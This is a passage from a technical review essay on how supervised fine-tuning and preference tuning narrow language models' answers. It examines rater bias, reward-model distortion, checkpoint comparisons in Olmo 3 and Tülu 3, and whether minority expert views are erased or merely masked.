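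That calculation probably exaggerates the effect on expert views, because *Verbalized Sampling* measured likelihood per token. If two 100-token replies differ only in whether they support B, their average likelihood per token is almost the same. Spreading the difference in log-probability over 100 tokens would leave B at about 8.9%, even with β = 0.1. The helpfulness ratings may also use a different scale from Bradley-Terry rewards. Predictable text may also be easier to read, which is a legitimate reason to prefer it. The study is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but it didn't test whether they reject unusual claims.

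When a misconception is popular, a preference for familiar answers would favor it over the view most experts hold. Chat models do well on TruthfulQA, which tests for such misconceptions, so something else in post-training must outweigh that preference on these questions.

Raters' lack of expertise is another plausible reason, but the argument for it is mostly conjecture. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who stand in for a system's designers, raters who provide evidence about facts, and raters who have authority because they represent the public. Coyne argues that developers who want evidence about difficult facts should prioritize raters with relevant expertise. A representative sample of the public would be right for the third role but poorly suited to judging a dispute about superconductors. Developers may also check raters' answers against "gold-standard"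 labels that the developers wrote themselves. A rater who sides with a minority of experts could fail such a check, although Coyne doesn't report any cases.

Even an expert may be unable to tell which answer will turn out to be right. A geologist rating answers in 1920, for example, would have had sound reasons to mark down continental drift. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF can encourage inaccurate answers because raters give their approval before they see the consequences.

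Raters who recognize a correct minority view can also be outvoted. Developers often collect several judgements of the same pair and keep only the majority's verdict. As Coyne points out, this is defensible for factual questions when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong, because a majority is then more reliable than an individual. When raters are usually wrong, the majority is less reliable. If each of five raters independently has a 40% chance of choosing the correct answer B, the majority chooses it only 32% of the time. Keeping only the verdict also hides how close the vote was. If 60% of a large group prefers A, the vote is recorded only as a win for A, and the fitted reward gap has no upper limit, whereas keeping every judgement would give a gap of 0.405. In practice, the reward model's other training data and early stopping keep the gap finite.

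The format of the comparison can reverse which answer a reward model favours. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) considers queries with four responses, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. Even when a large majority of raters preferred GPT-4's style, the reward model could score GPT-3.5 higher because the votes for GPT-4 were split three ways. For example, if 60% of raters prefer A but see three versions of A and one of B, each version of A gets 20% of the votes and B gets 40%, so a reward model fitted to those votes would favour B. Comparing only two responses at a time largely avoids this problem.

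Nobody seems to have measured how often raters reject correct minority views. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by writing equally clear answers for both sides of resolved disputes, including some that the minority lost, and showing them to raters who don't know the outcome.

### What tuning does for the average user

Social choice theory, which studies how groups combine individual preferences, offers another way to judge tuning, by users' average satisfaction. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best average utility a tuned model could have achieved and the average utility it does achieve. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, average utility could have been three times as high.

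They give each user a utility from 0 to 1 for every answer, and assume that users choose between answers with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on their own utilities. The parameter s sets how reliably a user picks the answer with the higher utility. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty.)

Some distortion is unavoidable because a comparison doesn't show how much a user cares. Suppose s = 5 and a fifth of users get a utility of 1 from B and nothing from A, while the rest get 0.1 from A and nothing from B. The first group chooses B 99% of the time, and the second chooses A 62% of the time. Overall, users choose each answer almost exactly half the time, although B's average utility is about 2.5 times A's. If each user makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion much below s/2 when s is large.

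Nash learning achieves this minimum by training a model to be preferred at least half the time over any other model within the same KL limit. RLHF does worse. Without a penalty, its distortion is at least about s for large s, and with a penalty it can grow exponentially.

In the exponential case, the minority's answer wins. Most comparisons involve a third answer, C, which the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits mainly those comparisons and ranks the other two answers wrongly. It gives the higher reward to the one a tiny group strongly prefers, so the tuned model gives that answer nearly every time, although most users get more from the other. A model that gives one answer every time therefore isn't necessarily giving the majority's answer.

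Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that this failure comes from a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the starting model gives. They analysed a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. When the two sets of answers have the same distribution, its distortion grows only in proportion to s, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. Otherwise, the distortion also depends on the size of the mismatch, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is a convincing answer to the exponential result, and it gives developers a practical reason to collect comparisons of the model's own responses. Not all developers do this. Olmo 3's preference pairs, for example, came from two other models.

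Neither result is very reassuring about minority expert views. Without a KL limit, a model that always gives the answer with the highest average utility has a distortion of 1. RLHF could therefore be a "decent utilitarian aligner", as Oko and colleagues put it, and still remove B. Utility also differs from accuracy, since users may be happier with a familiar answer than with a correct one.

### Where real training departs from the formula

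The formula describes a perfectly flexible model trained to the optimum, with a known reward for every answer. Real training meets none of these conditions, and the resulting errors don't all go in the same direction.

Raters rarely compare A and B on the question a tester cares about. Even on that question, if a model gives B 10% of the time, only 18% of random pairs of its answers contain one of each. The reward gap between A and B must therefore come largely from what the reward model learned on other questions. The reward model also scores entire replies, so a well-organized defence of B may score higher than a careless defence of A. Preference tuning normally starts from the model after supervised fine-tuning, so if that stage has already reduced B from 10% to 2%, preference tuning multiplies the lower odds.

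GX-Chen and colleagues found that training can narrow a model's answers further than the formula predicts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer and 0 for anything else. Because the rewards were equal, the odds between 1 and 2 should not have changed. But all but one of the runs with ordinary KL penalties ended with a single answer, usually 1, which the model had favoured at the start. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar weakness in finished instruction-tuned models, which gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when the prompt called for an even spread.

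This is probably due in part to how training updates a model. In a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, standard reinforcement learning raises the score of each rewarded answer in proportion to its current probability. If the model answers "1" in 45% of its samples, "2" in 5%, and something invalid in the rest, the score for "1" initially rises nine times as fast as the score for "2". A strong penalty would eventually restore the original odds, but a weak one may not before training ends. If the same thing happens in preference tuning, a minority view could lose ground even when raters like it as much as the majority view.

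Preference tuning may not always reduce the variety of a model's answers to the same extent. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a chat model with a learned reward, the average number of distinct answers per prompt fell from 4.01 to 3.88 with one algorithm and to 3.96 with another. Both changes were within the margin of error.

Stopping training early helps preserve the minority answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in an idealized case without a penalty, the log-odds between two answers change at a rate proportional to their reward gap, so training time plays the role of 1/β. Stopping after one unit of time would leave B at 6.9%, while stopping after ten would leave it at 0.19%. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the bias they describe but cannot remove it, because training still moves toward the same target.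 Some reinforcement learning omits the penalty entirely, and according to *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), a model trained this way may put all its probability on the response with the highest reward. In such a run, the stopping point may matter more than anything else in the formula.

A tester can check how much these departures matter if a developer has released the reward model, the value of β, and the models from just before and just after preference tuning. The reward model's average scores for replies that support A and B give a rough prediction of B's new share. If B's measured share is far lower than predicted, raters' preferences alone don't explain the loss.

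## Comparing a model before and after each stage of training

Few developers release copies of a model from just before and just after preference tuning, so most of the evidence on what each stage does comes from two open model families, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. In both, supervised fine-tuning usually removes more variety from a model's answers than preference tuning does. None of these studies used questions with a recorded split among experts, so they don't show whether the models lost minority expert views.

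### Making the comparison fair

Each copy of the model, or checkpoint, should start from the weights of the previous one, with a single stage of training in between. Meta's Llama 3.1 doesn't meet this condition because the company ran several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling (keeping only the best of several generated answers) and DPO before releasing the Instruct version. Comparing that version with the base model measures the combined effect of all these rounds. The problem is less obvious in Olmo 3, which has a reasoning version, Think, and a version that answers directly, Instruct. SFT for Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so comparing the Instruct SFT model with the base model measures the effect of two rounds of SFT.

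The sampling settings should also match. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran every Olmo 3 model at temperature 0.6 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. The base model's answers had 11% less semantic variety at these settings than at its recommended ones, a small drop next to the losses the study found. But these settings can remove an answer the model would otherwise give 10% of the time, so temperature 1 with no cutoff is better for finding minority answers.

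Finding a prompt that works for both models is harder. A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested three ways of getting metaphors out of base models. The plainest prompt was an unfinished sentence, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Another put three well-known metaphors first, and the last opened with "Sure! Happy to help." After the plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. After the "Happy to help" prompt, it compared time to a river in 87% of its responses.

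A tester can make the same base model look varied or uniform by changing a few words in the prompt. Testers can best guard against this by trying several formats and giving the tuned model the same plain text as the base model, so that the format and the training don't change together.

Finally, researchers need to group answers by meaning. In Karouzos and colleagues' story-writing task, a score for variety in word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who counted only phrases would have concluded that training made the stories more diverse.

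### Early comparisons

The first studies met few of these conditions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) measured the probabilities that nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs gave to the answer options for 1,498 US opinion poll questions. OpenAI's feedback-tuned models matched American opinion less well than its base models did, but AI21's tuned model behaved much like a base model. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option, and on contentious topics it came closer to the most common view among liberals and moderates than to the actual spread of views in those groups. The vendors did not fully describe their training, and the study could not separate the effects of SFT from those of later stages. Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF improved generalization but reduced the variety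 of outputs, according to Parikh's *The One-Word Census* (2026).

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Researchers have since used released checkpoints to examine one stage at a time. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six "RL-Zero" models trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values. For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 answers, deleted any written reasoning, and used embeddings to calculate the average distance in meaning between the answers.

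The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference at SFT to the training data. Only two models wrote Think's reasoning examples, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint, and its own SFT then raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level. That is good evidence that SFT can widen a model's answers as well as narrow them, but it doesn't show what the Instruct data would have done to a fresh base model.

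The DPO figure for Think is small partly because little variety remained after SFT. DPO removed about 11% of the remaining variety in Think and 37% in Instruct. For a minority answer, comparing odds makes more sense. If B falls from 10% to 2% at SFT and then to 1% at DPO, SFT lowers its share by eight percentage points and DPO by only one. But SFT divides the odds of B by about 5.4, and DPO still divides them by about 2.

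Since Olmo 3's preference pairs came largely from other models, neither DPO figure shows how much human raters' choices would have narrowed the answers.

The averages also conceal large differences between tasks.

| Task | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (values and contested topics) | −75% | −3% | −65% | −11% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −66% | −13% | −8% | −48% |
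| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −64% | −6% | −39% | +21% |
| CRUXEval (reasoning about code) | −60% | −8% | −9% | −63% |
| Story writing | −56% | −6% | −49% | −9% |

PRISM is probably the closest of these to an open expert dispute, and SFT caused most of the loss of variety there in both versions. On TruthfulQA, Instruct kept nearly all its variety until DPO. A tester who knows only that a model went through SFT and DPO can't predict which stage caused the loss on a particular kind of question.

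The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but they also improved much less. They got between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and about 93% for Think, and a judge model rated their stories no better than the base model's. They may have stayed varied partly because training hardly changed how they answer.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to test whether the reasoning was making the samples more alike. On PRISM, variety rose only slightly, from 0.091 to 0.102. In summaries of Reddit posts, it doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, although the summaries also got much worse. Their conclusion that turning off reasoning recovers no variety on any task is therefore too strong.

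### Fewer errors or fewer alternatives

A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers, and that loss of variety isn't worth reversing. To separate this loss from others, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and measured variety among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. Any loss among the correct answers can't come from removing errors.

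On GSM8K, for example, the base model scored 0.172 for variety among all answers and 0.135 among correct ones. The finished Think model scored 0.051 and 0.050. Variety fell by 0.121 overall and by 0.085 among correct answers, which suggests that about 70% of the loss was real narrowing rather than the removal of wrong answers. The study's estimates for mathematics are a little lower, presumably because they are averaged over more models.

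| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following formatting instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, the base model rarely wrote a working program, so most of its variety consisted of different ways to fail.

Even the "real" narrowing may not be a loss of competing views, because correct solutions to a mathematics problem all reach the same number and can differ only in method, explanation or wording. Losing a second way to solve an equation matters much less than losing a second theory of superconductivity.

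Splitting the loss this way requires an answer key, which neither open disputes nor PRISM has. Think lost 78% of its variety on PRISM. Some of that variety surely came from poor replies, since a judge model preferred Think's replies to the base model's about 94% of the time. Replies that wander off the subject count as variety because they differ widely in meaning. The 78% could therefore be mostly rambling rather than opinions, or the reverse.

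### When the most common answer is wrong

Majority voting (sampling several answers and keeping the most frequent one) usually improves accuracy. With 16 samples, it raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.0% to 80.4%. The Think model gained only 0.4 points because its samples nearly always agreed. But on TruthfulQA, voting lowered accuracy for every model, including the base model (from 10.0% to 8.6%) and the Think model (from 8.6% to 6.9%).

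Karouzos and colleagues explain that the models settle on the misconception each question was written to test. Voting then discards the correct samples. If 40% of a model's samples are correct and the rest share one misconception, a vote among 16 samples is correct about 21% of the time, with ties broken at random.

They add that narrowing makes this error worse. That is true in principle, but the scores are poor evidence for it. Voting hurt the base model almost as much as it hurt Think, so the misconceptions were already the most common answers before any tuning. Accuracy was between 7% and 12% for every model, which is suspiciously low for a benchmark where chat models usually do well, so many true answers may have been marked wrong.

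If the marking is consistent, pass@16 (at least one correct answer in 16 samples) is more informative, because it can detect the loss of a correct minority answer even when ordinary accuracy hardly changes. For Instruct, it fell from 28.5% in the base model to 24.0% after SFT, 20.8% after DPO and 19.6% at the end of training. For Think, SFT lowered it to 21.5% and DPO to 13.8%, then reinforcement learning raised it to 19.3%. In this one test, DPO removed a substantial share of the correct answers that had survived SFT. The questions concern popular misconceptions, so many of those answers were probably the majority view among experts.

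### Which views disappeared

Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their study, which is that they can detect that a model's answers have narrowed but cannot determine which perspectives it no longer gives. A model could drop every dissenting position and still give varied answers, or keep the positions that matter even though its answers look much less varied.

PRISM measured both the distance in meaning between answers and how often they contradicted one another. On the contradiction scale, 1 is neutral and higher values mean more contradiction than agreement. The base model scored 1.09, Instruct 0.95 and Think 1.04. Think's replies had become much more alike in meaning but still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed. The study could not determine whether Think was taking different positions or was just incoherent, which would require sorting the replies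 by position.

Embedding scores have a related weakness, since they can be high even when two replies express different ideas. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models were converging on the same ideas, partly because replies to the same prompt were so similar. They compared these replies with replies to unrelated prompts, which share no topic or format and were bound to look different. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues instead tested pairs of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still passed the 0.8 similarity threshold that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

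Some of the effect survived, since the original same-prompt pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often. But two essays with the same headings and tone can have similar embeddings even when they reach opposite conclusions. Part of the 62% loss in Think could therefore come from a shared style. Nobody knows how large that part is, because Karouzos and colleagues used a different embedding model and measured changes instead of using a fixed threshold.

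### What was already in the base model

Fortier and colleagues argue that post-training gets too much blame. In their account, models learn to favour certain answers during pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning only reveals and strengthens these preferences.

Their first piece of evidence is weak. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. For most prompts, the replies had an average similarity above 0.7 straight after SFT, and later stages added only a little. But Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so a score just above 0.7 doesn't show that two replies share an idea. They also left the base models out of this test because they are hard to prompt, so it can't show whether replies were already this similar before SFT.

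The fine-tuning experiments are better because they count ideas directly. Fortier and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. The tuned model still tended to use one particular comparison for four of the five topics. They then added a single metaphor for each topic and trained again. When the new metaphor used the model's most common comparison, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of samples. When it used the sixth most common, that comparison appeared in only 1% to 12% of samples. Adding a metaphor that likened time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of samples.

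Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their own follow-up contradicts the second claim, because five to seven copies of an implausible time metaphor were enough to teach it. Commercial SFT uses millions of examples, so a position repeated in them could easily take hold. The amplification finding is still useful because, if it carries over to expert views, a few SFT examples supporting the majority will shift a model more than the same number supporting the minority.

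The choice of time as the topic also makes the result look stronger. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, and 80.5% of responses from 15 models mentioned a river. When Fortier and colleagues asked base models about hope, the most common comparison appeared in only 29% to 34% of samples, even after the assistant-style opening.

Parikh avoids embeddings by asking models for one-word answers in 96 categories, as in "Name a tree". He measures how often a model gives the most common answer among 105 chat models, such as "oak". The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B gave that answer 23% of the time. The figure rose to 54% after SFT and 58% after DPO, then fell to 57% after reinforcement learning. In Tülu 3 8B, it rose from 5% to 22% after SFT, then fell slightly at each later stage.

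Part of the jump at SFT comes from the model learning to answer the question at all. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities of about six popular answers in each category, which requires no sampling. The Olmo base model already ranked the common answer first in 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. The figure was still 68% after SFT, but the leading answer's share of the probability rose from 44% to 58%.

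This supports Fortier and colleagues more strongly than their own similarity scores do, and it also fits the large losses in Olmo 3. Pretraining can determine which answer leads while post-training determines by how much. For minority answers, the margin matters more than the ranking, because B can fall from 10% to 0.1% without changing the ranking.

Even the ranking has exceptions. When asked to pick any word, the Olmo base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 samples. After SFT, it was the most common choice, at 14%. DPO cut it to 7% and reinforcement learning to 2%, so here preference tuning reduced a bias toward the word that SFT had introduced.

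### Lost spread across countries

Survey questions at least provide a human distribution to compare with. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave models short profiles of real people from 12 countries and had them answer six World Values Survey questions as those people. Ziaei divides the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones, so 1 means the spread is the same. The paper reports this ratio separately for five rich Western countries and for the other seven, which include Nigeria, Bangladesh and Brazil.

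| Checkpoint | All countries | Rich Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B base | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) halved the spread and opened a gap between the two groups of countries that hadn't existed before. The share of individual answers the model got right rose only from 50.3% to 51.2%. Preference tuning with DPO then restored a little of the spread, which is evidence against blaming preference tuning for lost opinions.

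The base model's answers were too spread out, so SFT may have removed some noise. But its answers were also closest overall to the real distribution, which suggests the extra spread was not all noise. A bigger worry is that the base model received plain text to complete while the others received a chat prompt, so the step from base to SFT includes a change of format. All the models ran at temperature 0, so the spread reflects only differences between profiles.

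Ziaei then trained the Tülu DPO model further on survey answers. It became more accurate, and its spread fell to 0.50 overall and 0.11 for Nigeria. It answered "never" for all 1,544 simulated people when asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, although real Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a ten-point scale. Raising the temperature to 1 increased the overall spread only from 0.50 to 0.51. Ziaei tested this only on models with the extra survey training, so a higher temperature might restore more of the spread in an ordinary chat model.

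The survey question about wife-beating is a fair test of a model meant to simulate survey answers. It is a poor measure of what a general assistant has lost in training, because few people would want a chatbot to argue for wife-beating in proportion to its support in Kenya.

### Erased or masked

When B stops appearing in a model's answers, training may have erased it, so that the model no longer represents the view at all, or masked it, leaving the information in place but keeping it out of ordinary replies. Users see the same thing either way, but a masked view should be much easier to bring back.

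The most direct before-and-after comparison concerns party politics. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and argued for abortion access in response to another prompt. The Instruct model described Medicare for All neutrally and listed arguments on both sides of abortion access.

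Tam then compared the models' internal activations. Earlier work had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the Instruct model's activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. A classifier based on that direction ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time, so the model's activations still separate the parties very well even though its output is neutral. Activations for the 84 prompts spanned a range of 1.75 along this direction in the base model and about 0.40 in the Instruct model. Shifting the Instruct model's activations along the direction generally made its output more partisan, though sometimes in favor of the party opposite the one intended.

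Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure intact but disconnected it from the output. The steering result is the best evidence for this, because a model with no partisan content left would be unlikely to produce any when steered. The comparison of ranges is less convincing because the direction came from the Instruct model, and Tam acknowledges that scores along it may not measure partisanship in the base model. A chat template could also make the Instruct model's activations more alike by adding the same tokens to every prompt, so anyone repeating the test should give both models identical text.

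Some of the findings could also suggest a partial loss. Tam identified five internal features that respond to particular policy arguments, such as attacks on Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns. These features were sometimes active in the base model but never in the Instruct model. Tam takes this as a sign of disconnection, but a test of 84 prompts can't rule out that training destroyed some of the detail, or that other prompts would activate the features in the Instruct model.

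Findings about party politics also may not generalize to expert disagreement. Partisan arguments are so common on the web that each appears thousands of times in a model's training data, and recognizing a Republican tweet is much easier than reproducing a dissenting theory of superconductivity. A view that only a handful of papers support may be far easier to erase than a partisan one.

The Olmo 3 results suggest masking but don't settle the matter. Reinforcement learning restored a little of Think's variety, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that it brought back answers that earlier stages had suppressed. Instruct recovered much more variety during SFT, but this is harder to interpret because the new examples could have taught the model new answers instead of uncovering old ones.

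For a given expert dispute, a tester could write short statements of A and B and measure their relative probability at every checkpoint, once after a chat prompt and once after plain text, such as the opening of a review article. If the odds of B fall sharply only after the chat prompt, training has masked the view. If they fall sharply in both cases, erasure is more likely, but the tester should still ask the model who disagrees with A and why. If the model can describe the dissenters' case accurately, it hasn't lost that case, even if it rarely gives B as its own answer.

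## Checking whether lost views reappear inside one longer answer

A tuned model that never gives a minority view as its final answer may still describe that view in every reply. If so, counting final answers overstates the loss of diversity. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, tuning would have replaced distributional pluralism, where the model gives each answer about as often as a given population does, with Overton pluralism, where a single reply presents the range of reasonable views.

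### Longer answers that take both sides

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) made the first detailed case for this reading in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They compared the base and Chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, drawing five answers to each. On the controversial questions, the average word overlap between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in Chat, where 1 means identical vocabulary. But Chat's answers were about eleven times as long. They used GPT-4 to sort all the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while Chat's answers shifted strongly towards "both" and were much more consistent from sample to sample.

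Lake and colleagues then looked for information that Chat had dropped. They paired each Chat answer with five base answers and had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content the Chat answer covered. Base answers with a lot of content missing from the Chat answer tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated what Chat had written. They concluded that tuning mainly filters out poor content and combines the useful remainder into one reply.

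That is good evidence about ordinary information, but the test could easily miss a minority expert view. The answers were sampled at temperature 0.5, which lowers the probability of a one-token answer from 10% to about 1%. Five samples would then contain it only about 6% of the time, so the base model would rarely have shown the view that Chat was supposed to have lost. The helpfulness rating is also a poor guide to whether a view matters. A base answer that bluntly asserts B in one sentence may be correct and still get a low rating, and its absence from Chat's answer would then be counted as quality control.

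Some of the questions also had settled answers. One is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and an answer that presents both sides creates false balance.

In a second experiment, Lake and colleagues tried to make base models imitate the tuned ones without training. They put example questions and tuned answers in the prompt, and in the version with the most help, they added a summary of the target answer. With that summary, the best of five Llama 2 base answers had an average word overlap of 0.33 with Chat's answer on the open-ended questions, compared with 0.34 between two of Chat's own answers. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. The comparison favors the base model because it sets the best of five attempts against an average. It does show that the base model could already write long, many-sided answers when the prompt specified what to include, but it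 provides little evidence about whether the model would have brought up B unprompted.

Lake and colleagues caution that they tested only small models on two English datasets, and that their results don't show that models handle diverse viewpoints well in high-stakes settings. Llama 2 and the Mistral model they used are now several generations old.

### Variety among usable answers

A related argument is that variety counts only if the answers are good. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama and Tülu models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs per task. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors, and two valid programs as different if they produced different outputs. By this measure, preference-tuned models were more diverse than base models or those with only supervised fine-tuning.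 The same was true of short stories, for which GPT-4.1 mini judged quality and similarity.

Suppose 8 of a base model's 32 programs run and all 8 behave differently, while 28 of a tuned model's programs run but show only 14 different behaviours. The tuned model offers more usable variety, even though half of its working programs are duplicates. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than models after SFT, and Karouzos and colleagues found much the same for correct mathematics answers in Olmo 3.

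The programming score is flawed because it counts a working program and a broken one as a diverse pair. If half of the 32 samples were broken and the other half were the same working program, the score would still be about 0.52 out of 1. Part of the improvement could therefore come from more of the programs working. The story score doesn't have this problem.

Choosing a quality filter is difficult for expert views. A computer can check whether a program runs, but a judge who marks down the minority view for being unusual would remove it from the data before anyone measured its loss.

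Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, filtered for relevance instead, extracting only the climate-related keywords from each answer. They asked base and post-trained models from eight families for the best solution to the climate crisis, in 64 wordings with 50 samples each. Post-training made renewable energy far more common. Its odds of appearing in the large post-trained models were about 45 times those in the smaller base models. Nuclear energy, social and political approaches, and alternative economic systems all became rarer, so post-training reduced relevant proposals as well as rambling.

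This doesn't refute Lake and colleagues, because the prompts asked for one sentence, which leaves no room for several proposals. But people who ask for short answers get a narrower range of views without the longer answer that could make up for it. The pattern varied between models, and some newer commercial models mentioned nuclear energy much more often than the open post-trained models did.

### What people argue and models leave out

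Longer texts are a fairer test of the models. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and models on the same debate questions. The human essays were 1,039 responses, typically about 350 words long, to 195 *New York Times* debates, and 448 longer responses from 61 *Boston Review* forums. GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax models wrote 23,381 essays on these questions. Another Gemini model extracted each essay's main argument and supporting arguments, then judged which arguments overlapped.

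The table gives the share of arguments that nobody else in the same group made. The diversified prompt asked a model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible.

| | Human writers | Models, default prompt | Models, diversified prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% | 45–82% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% | not given here |
| Supporting arguments, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% | 22.9% |
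| Supporting arguments, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% | not given here |

One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. By default, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but not pursuing total sterility, a position that two of the nine human writers shared. Another writer argued that standards of hygiene differ between cultures and cause misunderstandings. Even with the diversified prompt, only one of the five models made that argument. The default essay sounds balanced, but it compromises between two positions and leaves out others that the human writers took.

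Kim and colleagues calculated the 3.4% from one representative main argument per model, so it shows that different companies' models converge on the same typical argument. It doesn't measure how much one model varies between samples, because choosing a representative discards that model's own minority answers. The diversified figures of 45% or more describe each model separately, so they aren't directly comparable with the 3.4%.

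The share of human arguments that the models recovered is more relevant here. With the diversified prompt, a typical model produced about half of the distinct main arguments people made in the *New York Times* debates. All five models together produced 73.9%. They missed rare arguments more often, recovering 98.1% of those made by several people but only 67.8% of those made by one person.

Some of that gap would exist between any two groups of writers, but Kim and colleagues had no second human group to measure how much. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) did include one, although its tasks were listing uses for objects, naming unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. In the fan fiction task, a second group of people wrote something close to 88.5% of the first group's passages, while five tuned models at temperature 1 averaged 53.4%. The models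 fell furthest behind on the most unusual passages. If debates are similar, chance differences between groups explain only a small part of what the models miss.

Supporting arguments bear more directly on what a single long answer contains. Kim and colleagues compared essays that shared a main argument and found that the models still gave the same few reasons for it. They also tried a position-guided prompt, which supplied a real writer's main argument, tone and anonymized biography. When five models wrote on behalf of the same person, only 6.8% of their supporting arguments were unique. When one model wrote on behalf of different people, the average was 18.4%, less than half the human figure. People tended to cite particular cases, such as the flood defences that failed in Hurricane Sandy, while models more often used general principles. A model can therefore state a dissenter's conclusion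 but omit the evidence that persuaded them.

The models' essays were also more alike in structure. In the *New York Times* debates, the models followed a supporting paragraph directly with a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for people, who more often wrote another supporting paragraph.

Kim and colleagues tested no base models, so their results don't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Writing an essay that defends one thesis is also a different task from answering a question. An essay might describe B fairly as an objection before rejecting it, and the counts of main and supporting arguments might not include that description.

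Their test of automatic evaluators does connect the results to tuning. They ran two reward models trained on human preferences on human essays from 102 debates. One favoured essays whose main argument other writers shared over essays with a unique main argument in 74.7% of the debates, and the other did so in 67.0%. This may be because common arguments are better on average, since an evaluator that scored argument quality also favoured them, in 62.0% of debates. The test is still more direct evidence than the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues measured, because it concerns the argument as well as the wording. Training against such a reward model would probably make rare arguments rarer, whether or not they were correct.

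### Do people find their own view in the answer?

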